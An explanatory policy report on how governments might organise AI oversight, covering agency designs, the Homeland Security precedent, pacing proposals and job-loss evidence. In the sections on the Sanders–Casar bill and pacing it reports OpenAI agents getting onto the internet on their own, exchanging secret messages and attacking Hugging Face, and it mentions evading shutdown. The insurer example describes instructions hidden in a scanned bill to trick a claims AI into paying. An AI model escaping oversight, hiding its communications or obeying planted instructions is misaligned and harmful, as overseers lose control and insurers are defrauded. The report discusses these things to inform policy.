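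Etzioni and Gates could both cite the European Union in support of their views. The European Commission is a decades-old body with a new policy, much as Etzioni recommends. But it needed a new law, the AI Act, and set up a new AI Office within its own staff to apply it. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years after the proposal. Giving an existing institution a new job can therefore take longer than the three years Etzioni allows.

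Some of the most urgent work requires no new body or law. The day after Gates published his essay, an open letter on cyber defense from 154 organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, appeared on OpenAI's website. According to Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning* (2026), the organizations asked governments to coordinate threat intelligence and incident response better, fund understaffed essential services, and widen access to defensive AI for hospitals, water utilities and local governments. Existing agencies could start on most of this immediately. For attacks that Gates considers imminent, starting early matters more than dividing responsibility more neatly.

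### One employer and many agencies

Gates's reply to the case for existing agencies is that each of them sees only its own part of the problem. An invented example helps to test this. Suppose a large American insurer replaces 4,000 claims handlers, each earning $60,000 a year, with AI agents that read claims, decide them and send out the money. Several parts of government would notice:

- **Labor.** The insurer would normally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff to the workers, the state and the local government. Federal law does not require the notice to say whether AI was the cause. The Department of Labor helps to fund retraining, but it cannot stop the layoff. It does not even enforce the notice rule, which is up to workers and local governments to take to court.
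- **Tax.** The Internal Revenue Service would lose the payroll taxes on $240 million of wages, about $37 million a year if one counts both the employer's and the workers' shares. Confidentiality law limits what it can tell other agencies about a single company, and only Congress can change the tax rules that favor software over staff.
- **Consumer protection.** States regulate most insurance, so a customer whose claim the AI wrongly rejected would complain to a state insurance department. An insurer that operates nationwide has to satisfy more than 50 such regulators. The FTC has little authority over insurance where state law already covers it.
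- **Discrimination.** If the insurer dismissed mostly older workers, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate.
- **Security.** Criminals might learn to hide instructions to the AI in a scanned repair bill and so trick it into paying. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could warn the insurer about this but could not generally order it to fix the weakness. The FBI would get involved once the money had gone.

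Gates is right that no agency would see the whole case, but most of the gaps have an obvious fix that an existing agency could make. Congress could require employers to report when AI caused a layoff. State insurance departments could require that a person review every rejected claim. Etzioni's approach would address such gaps one at a time, often before a new body could start work.

Existing agencies would do less well if 30 insurers made the same change in one year. State governments would receive many layoff notices, federal tax receipts would fall, and dozens of insurance departments would receive complaints, each at a different time. Nobody would have the job of putting these signs together. A national coordinating body could do it, but so, probably, could a statistics office with enough money and legal access to tax records.

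The agencies could also have conflicting goals. Automated claims handling might make insurance cheaper for millions of people while eliminating 4,000 jobs. Having a person check every payment would reduce fraud and save some of those jobs, but it would raise premiums again. Congress has not given any agency the authority to weigh all of these effects, and a new body would also need a law to grant it that authority. The divided responsibility Gates describes is partly a lack of legislation, which Congress could pass with or without creating a new institution.

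### Three designs for a coordinating body

How much a new body could add depends on its powers. The three obvious designs in the United States are a White House office, a Cabinet department, and an independent regulator run by commissioners with fixed terms. Each would have different powers over money, rules and other agencies.

| Design | Budgets | Rules for companies | Other agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
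| White House office | Usually advises on agencies' spending; a law could give it more say | Normally cannot write binding rules | Influences them as far as the president backs it |
| Department | Manages its own money and that of the agencies it absorbs | Can write binding rules where Congress allows | Commands those inside it but not those outside |
| Independent regulator | Manages only its own money | Can write and enforce binding rules in its field | Has no command over them |

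A White House office is the quickest to set up, since a president can create one by executive order. A later president can close it as easily, unless Congress has put it in law. ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* describes an earlier AI office that Congress did put in law, through a 2020 act, and that opened after Congress overrode a presidential veto. Its work included promoting federal investment in research and cooperating with other countries on open markets. Its purpose was to help AI advance, so it is not a fair test of an office meant to manage the consequences. But it shows that a legal mandate for coordination will not produce the kind of plan Gates wants unless it covers jobs and safety as well as research.

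A department would have more influence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of a wider bill. It would be difficult to decide what to put in it, because health officials need to understand AI in hospitals and bank examiners need to understand AI in lending. Moving these people to the new department would weaken their current agencies, but without them the department would be one more agency for the others to negotiate with.

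An independent regulator would suit the narrower job of controlling frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told ABC News in June 2026 that his company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments "in a narrow way", as Hutchinson reports. A commission with technical staff could do that, but it could do very little about retraining, schools or taxes, and so would leave most of Gates's list unaddressed.

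Agencies' independence has also become less secure. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for cause. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that works on AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is a problem for Etzioni as well as Gates, because an existing agency with the right policies may still be unable to apply them against the president's wishes.

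The office in the December letter, which would direct AI policy from within the executive branch, most resembles the White House design. Marsano says it would oversee strategy, standards and regulation. That would be a broad role for a White House office and would probably require a law. The letter leaves enforcement to federal regulators and does not propose a new department.

This brings Gates's position much closer to Etzioni's than the essay did. Each existing agency could keep its staff and adopt its own AI policies while a small office kept the policies consistent. The two might still disagree about authority. If the labor and health departments wanted conflicting policies, Gates would have the office set the priority, whereas Etzioni has not said who should decide. They also disagree about international bodies. Etzioni's advice against new agencies was mainly about the United States,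 but he also objected to waiting for global ones.

The Trump administration has already created something like a coordinating office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. Clayton also chairs a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. When Gates asked in August whom he should talk to at the White House, the answer was unclear, but there is now at least a named official in charge of AI.

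It is less clear whether Clayton has a plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter to him and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, from two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds. They urged a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing cyber threat from AI, so they evidently thought there was more to do. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, and someone in that post may give more attention to hackers than to workers such as insurance clerks.

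A task force may also end with the president who set it up. Newer programs at existing agencies have the same problem. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, and its leader, Darío Gil, told Axios that for the mission to last, Congress needs to provide more research money and write it into law. If a program inside an established department needs its own law, an AI office that has to direct other departments needs one even more.

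Britain has chosen a lighter arrangement, a new Cabinet committee on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that he would chair it, in a statement that his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. It needs no legislation and hardly any money, and with the prime minister in the chair it can settle disputes between ministries quickly. It has no inspectors and cannot fine companies, so it can only coordinate powers that ministries and regulators already hold. It also depends on the prime minister's continued interest. Still, a government can use such a committee to meet part of Gates's demand for somebody in charge without founding an agency.

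### The Department of Homeland Security as a precedent

Gates compares his proposal to the reorganization that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The largest result of that reorganization was the Department of Homeland Security, which now has a record of more than two decades to judge.

In October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush set up the Office of Homeland Security in the White House under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge could advise and coordinate, but he did not control the agencies' budgets or staff, and members of Congress complained that he lacked the authority to make the agencies work together. Bush at first resisted creating a department, but he changed his mind in June 2002 and signed the Homeland Security Act, which created one, on 25 November that year.

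The department opened in January 2003 and took in most of its 22 agencies on 1 March, less than 18 months after the attacks. They had roughly 170,000 employees and included the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). So large new institutions do not always arrive too late, which is Etzioni's fear. But Congress moved this fast because almost 3,000 people had died, and Gates is asking it to act before anything comparable happens.

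Making the department work took far longer than opening it. In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the department's transformation on its list of high-risk programs. It warned that a change on this scale could take five to seven years. Several agencies brought serious management problems with them, and the department had to combine the agencies' accounts, computers and personnel systems while they kept guarding ports and borders. Auditors did not give all of its financial statements a clean opinion until 2013. The GAO has since narrowed its concerns, but the department's information technology and financial management were still on the list in 2025.

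Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, two and a half years after the merger, and killed more than 1,300 people. FEMA had been an independent agency that reported directly to the president. By the time of the storm it was part of a department preoccupied with terrorism, and it had lost staff, money and much of its disaster preparedness work. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House of Representatives committee report, found failures at every level of government, including slow and confused decisions by the department's leaders.

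FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security was only partly to blame for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina. City and state officials ordered the evacuation of New Orleans too late, and FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. Congress kept FEMA in the department after Katrina, but in 2006 it restored the agency's preparedness work and made it harder for the department to reorganize the agency again. Even so, Katrina shows how a new priority can crowd out an agency's older duties after a merger. An AI department that absorbed health or banking experts could likewise pull them away from their existing work.

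When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it reorganized the executive branch much more thoroughly than its own committees. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that at least 88 congressional committees and subcommittees had some authority over the department, and it urged each chamber to put one committee in charge. Both chambers now have a main committee for homeland security, but other committees have kept much of their authority, and later counts of the panels involved exceeded 100. An AI office that covered Gates's 13 areas would have to deal with committees on taxes, labor, health, energy, defense and more, and none of his seven steps would consolidate their authority.

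Etzioni sees this history as a strong argument against a department but a weaker one against the office Gates now wants, which would not merge agencies. Ridge's office is the closer parallel, and it failed to satisfy Congress because Ridge could not make the agencies cooperate. An AI office that could only convene meetings would probably disappoint Gates in the same way.

The director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in December 2004, is a better precedent for Gates. The new Department of Homeland Security had not included the FBI or the CIA, even though their failure to share information was one of the main problems the 9/11 Commission found. Congress left the agencies where they were but had the director put together their joint budget, which is very close to having a body that sets priorities across agencies. The director has often struggled to move money or people in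 agencies that belong to the Pentagon, but the post has a basis in law and has outlasted several presidents. Clayton, the current director, already chairs the AI task force. Congress could create a similar office for AI, with its own head and a say over agencies' AI budgets, while existing agencies still did nearly all of the work.

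## The case for slowing or stopping AI development

People who want AI to slow down think it will advance too quickly for new institutions to be ready in time. Europe's AI Act and the Department of Homeland Security both took years to get working. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a full day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code only four years earlier.

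The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments take years to build institutions that can manage AI.
2. AI capabilities advance substantially within months.
3. Some of the harm AI could do in the meantime, such as an engineered pandemic, is irreversible.
4. Therefore either AI development slows down or the rules come too late.

Gates accepts something close to the first three steps and concludes that governments should start building institutions now. Recent growth rates support the second step. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If those rates held for the three years it might take to set up a new regulator, capabilities would grow about 35-fold in software and nearly 150-fold in cybersecurity. Such figures usually measure the length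 of the tasks AI can complete, so they don't translate directly into danger, but a rule drafted in the first year could easily be obsolete by the third.

The conclusion is too strong, because governments could also move faster. Britain's Cabinet committee needed no legislation, and a law can let officials tighten limits without going back to the legislature. The argument is most convincing for institutions that need both a new law and new staff.

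### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. The bill has not become law. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers to allow time for federal rules.

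The new bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also make companies pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

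That regulator would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

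The human-performance test is very broad. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A court could therefore find that the ban covered a product already on sale. The disempowerment test is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is harder to apply because no one can safely test whether a system meets it.

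The sponsors' reasons are mostly about loss of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release also accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to back up their promises to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

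Sanders and Gates both want a central federal body for AI, but Sanders's bill would make companies pause until that body, a new department, is in place. Companies would then have a reason to want the department open quickly, while people who wanted the pause to last could delay its rules. The department could not enforce the pause before it existed, so an existing agency, presumably the Justice Department, would have to do so.

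In December, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers demanded a pause with a similar condition. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) wants it to last until enforceable and independently verified safeguards are in place. She would also prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Her pause is narrower than the bill's because it covers only systems with potentially catastrophic or existential risks, but someone would still have to decide which systems qualify and whether the safeguards work.

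### Pacing without a ban

Pacing means slowing development at the frontier without banning it. The term spread in July 2026 through an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI if needed. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents it as a call to slow down so that safety and security measures can catch up. The difference matters because a government could create tools for slowing AI and never use them.

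Some signatories wanted only a mild slowdown. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary one, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That would limit future acceleration without reducing the current pace, so it would do little for a legislature that already can't keep up.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He argued that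 an extra year or two of work now on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He added that a slowdown would give society time for public deliberation, which is the benefit closest to Gates's concerns.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by mid-September that development needed to slow, but the industry as a whole did not agree. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, reported that some leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

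Both companies published more detailed proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws to control its pace. These laws would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further in most areas, contrary to the Trump administration's plan to override state laws.

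Anthropic has started to slow its own development on a smaller scale. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

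Amodei would limit how fast AI becomes more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead argue for continuing to build smarter AI while capping how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The cap would apply even to well-behaved systems, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). It could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

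Such a cap would be hard to define. Fist and colleagues already consider AI superhuman at many aspects of software development, but it is weaker at other work, so developers would have to agree on whether the cap applied to each skill or to an average. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on any method.

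There are also reasons to be suspicious when leading companies ask for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause so that "societal structures" and alignment research could keep up. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that a pause would be convenient for a company earning billions of dollars, since its revenue would continue while its competitors stopped advancing. This is a fair objection to rules that would lock in the current ranking of companies, but it applies less to Anthropic's own delay, which left competitors free to continue.

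### What Gates endorses

Gates supported pacing AI development when he endorsed both companies' proposals in the December letter. Fried quotes him as writing that he has always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but that with AI "my feelings are different".

If Gates means to endorse everything in Amodei's second essay, he supports a waiting period for AI self-improvement and rejects a pause. He therefore accepts the case for slowing down, but none of the seven steps he asks Congress to take would limit the speed of development. Safety evaluations before release might delay a product, but the company could still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

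### How much time a slowdown would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated how much time Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposals would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay gains a median of only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and the new model can benefit from their ideas when pretraining starts in January.

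Waiting periods would do more, because they would slow the research itself:

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The forecasters want a much longer slowdown, so they have some interest in showing that Anthropic's steps fall short, but they welcome the waiting periods and recommend making them longer.

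*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" compared with the gap between American companies, which is rarely more than a few months. Such a delay may use up much of a company's lead and still give society almost no extra time. The weeks may also be worth more than estimated if Anthropic uses them to make its models harder to steal.

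Even a gain of 3.5 to 5 months would cover only about a tenth to a seventh of the three years a new regulator might need. If the timing argument is sound, the pacing now proposed is far too weak. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown.

### Rivals and incentives

A slowdown lasting years could let Chinese companies catch up with American ones. A federal law would bind every American company, so none would lose ground to another, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The Department of Homeland Security opened 16 months after the September 11 attacks. If a Department of Artificial Intelligence took as long, a pause that lasted until it opened could erase the American lead, unless export controls or an agreement also slowed China.

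Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This partly addresses Amodei's objection, because the pause could end if China refused to join. But the United States could still lose some of its lead if Lifland is wrong about how China would respond.

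Gates's own reply is broader. He does not expect even a global slowdown because the incentives "are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*. Events since August have weakened his argument only slightly. Anthropic has made a real sacrifice, and its main American competitor has asked for common limits, but no government has committed to a slowdown.

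The reply also raises a problem for his global AI organization. If the United States and China are too competitive to slow down together, they may be equally unwilling to let an international body restrict their most capable models. Gates can answer that a country gives up much less by sharing warnings about pathogens than by slowing its AI development. That answer works for a modest organization, but countries would have the same incentives to resist one with real power over frontier models as they have to resist a slowdown.

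### Measures worth taking at any speed

The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, is unsure whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm. So it looked for "low-regret" measures, which would be worth taking even if AI never became able to automate its own development. These measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, have small downsides or clear benefits, and avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They should also not slow the spread of existing AI or create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused.

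The institute found 23 such measures. It wants Congress to require companies to report incidents involving models they use only internally, and to protect employees who report dangers. It would also give the Commerce Department's AI standards center at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official, and have the White House specify each agency's responsibilities. Much of this would address Gates's complaint that nobody is in charge, and would do so through existing agencies, as Etzioni recommends.

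Some of the measures would also make a later slowdown possible. Fist and colleagues argue that governments need a public authority that society trusts to manage the pace of AI, and better verification to limit it by international agreement. By some estimates, barely 50 people work on verification. This partly reverses the timing argument, since a carefully targeted slowdown needs institutions before it can begin. A blunter limit might need fewer institutions. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would spare officials from judging how safe each model is.

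The institute's approach fits Gates's aims least well on jobs. If AI research became too risky, the institute would have companies shift resources to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. That could speed up job losses, because employers can replace people with the models they already have. Even the Sanders–Casar pause would leave most of those models in use, unless the courts read its definition of superintelligence broadly. Slowing frontier development would mainly postpone the job losses that depend on more capable AI, while Gates's token tax targets the use of AI that companies can already buy.

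## How large, fast and lasting the job losses may be

How much governments need to prepare depends on how many people AI puts out of work, how quickly, and how long those people take to find new jobs. The evidence is fairly good for the years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much weaker for the years Gates is worried about, because agents that can do a whole job are so new.

### What Gates predicts

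In his essay, Gates is more specific about which kinds of jobs are at risk than about how many. He thinks entry- and mid-level jobs are most at risk, and expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first affected. Tasks that now require trained workers, such as assessing loan applications, analyzing data and triaging patients, would follow. He expects many of these jobs to disappear for good, though fewer in software engineering than elsewhere. He also expects robots to compete for some physical work by the end of the decade.

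Gates does not forecast an unemployment rate and gives few dates. According to Pringle, he wrote in January 2026 that AI's impact on the job market would grow over the next five years, but that the transition might take longer than he expected. Axios's summary line for its report on the December letter refers to "Depression-scale job losses", but in the report itself Fried writes that Gates cited the Depression only for the scale of the government's response.

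Gates's boldest claim is that, unlike the unemployment of the 1930s, AI's impact "will not go away with an economic cycle". Many occupations have shrunk permanently while their workers moved to other work. His case for new institutions therefore depends on many displaced workers staying unemployed for a long time or settling for much worse jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Gates writes that employment has already fallen significantly among young workers in vulnerable jobs, but not among their older colleagues. This closely matches what three Stanford economists first reported in August 2025 and updated a year later. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from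 January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to where each started, employment of young workers was therefore 19 percent lower in the exposed groups than in the rest (89 versus 110 for every 100 workers at the start). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

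The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs became less likely to leave or be dismissed. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

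The study also used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to see what people in each occupation use AI for. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to the model, but not in the same way where they mostly used it to help with their own work. A general hiring slump would not produce this difference, which is therefore some of the best evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

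One explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest is that AI replaces knowledge from books and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained through experience. If so, Gates's forecast for mid-level jobs depends on AI acquiring knowledge of the kind workers gain through experience, or on firms learning to do without it. There is a small hint of this in the payroll data, where the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to the age of 30 in occupations with few college graduates.

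Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they give reasons for doubt. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 9 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, down from about 18 percent without that adjustment. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative employment has dropped by about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

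The most serious doubt is whether the ADP firms resemble the rest of the country. They are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers reached about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large government survey it was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. But those falls began in 2022, and ChatGPT was not available until the very end of that year.

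### Studies that found little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University has been studying whether AI is affecting the workforce as a whole. Its first report, summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most at-risk occupations should have shrunk, but the researchers found a broadly stable labor market. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

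The Danish evidence is more detailed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of AI chatbot adoption to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes over time among workers and workplaces with different levels of chatbot use. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, which presents the same research under an earlier title, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. That held even for intensive users and early-career jobs.

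Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that new graduates looking for work in the United States in the summer of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

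### Why the studies can disagree

Some of these results are compatible. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of employees, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. If a fifth of those jobs vanished, total employment would fall by about 1 percent over three and a half years, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. Young people who don't become programmers may also find other work. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in the exposed ones, so employment of the whole age group in the sample fell by only about 2 percent.

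Because the Danish findings cover early-career jobs, they are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Part of the difference may arise because a study of people who already have jobs misses graduates who were never hired. But Humlum and Vestergaard's workplace figures should reflect some of that missing hiring, and they show no effect either.

Researchers also measure exposure differently. Some estimate which tasks a model could do, while others count what people use it for, so a job can score high on one measure and low on the other. The choice of measure does not seem to explain the American result, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 10 to 13 percent with each.

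Interest rates are a more serious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate for young workers, from 17.9 to 17.8 percent. The measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate rises that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may not capture office work well. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

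Remote work is harder to rule out. Some economists think it makes firms less willing to train beginners, and it is most common in the jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made little difference to their results, but other researchers using online professional profiles found that it accounted for much of the apparent AI effect. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment among graduates in 2026 where remote work was more available.

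Job losses can also lag behind what AI can do, because a company has to buy the system, connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change everyone's duties before it can manage with fewer people. A summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* from Chicago's Booth business school describes Danish firms at this stage, giving staff new responsibilities, such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, before any change in pay or hours.

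This lag limits what any of the studies can show about Gates's forecast. The Danish results are about chatbots, which help a worker, while Gates is mainly concerned about agents that do the work unsupervised. The ADP records end in June 2026, and AI has improved a good deal since. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI* (2026), a guide to this research, gives AI's rapid development as one reason its effects are so hard to measure.

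### The job market at the end of 2026

The newest American figures show weak hiring, but nearly all the measures of layoffs are good. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Officials also cut their estimate for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

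Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want work already have it and employers cannot find more. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck with little hiring and little firing. Wages support her reading better than his. They grew by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer larger raises.

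AI does not obviously explain the November figures. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, the most of any sector Rainey lists, and language models can do little of that work. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. Openings do not always lead to hires, however, and the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent of employment, with layoffs at 1 percent.

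Over a longer period, white-collar work does look different from the rest of the economy. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

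The researchers attribute the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people, which agrees with the payroll study. They also warn that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of it. The timing supports that warning, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, too early for AI to have been the main cause of a decline.

### What economists forecast

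Forecasters agree more about 2026 than about later years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects about one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement has a larger impact. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition. The McKinsey Global Institute projects that 6 to 16 million Americans may need to change occupations by 2035.

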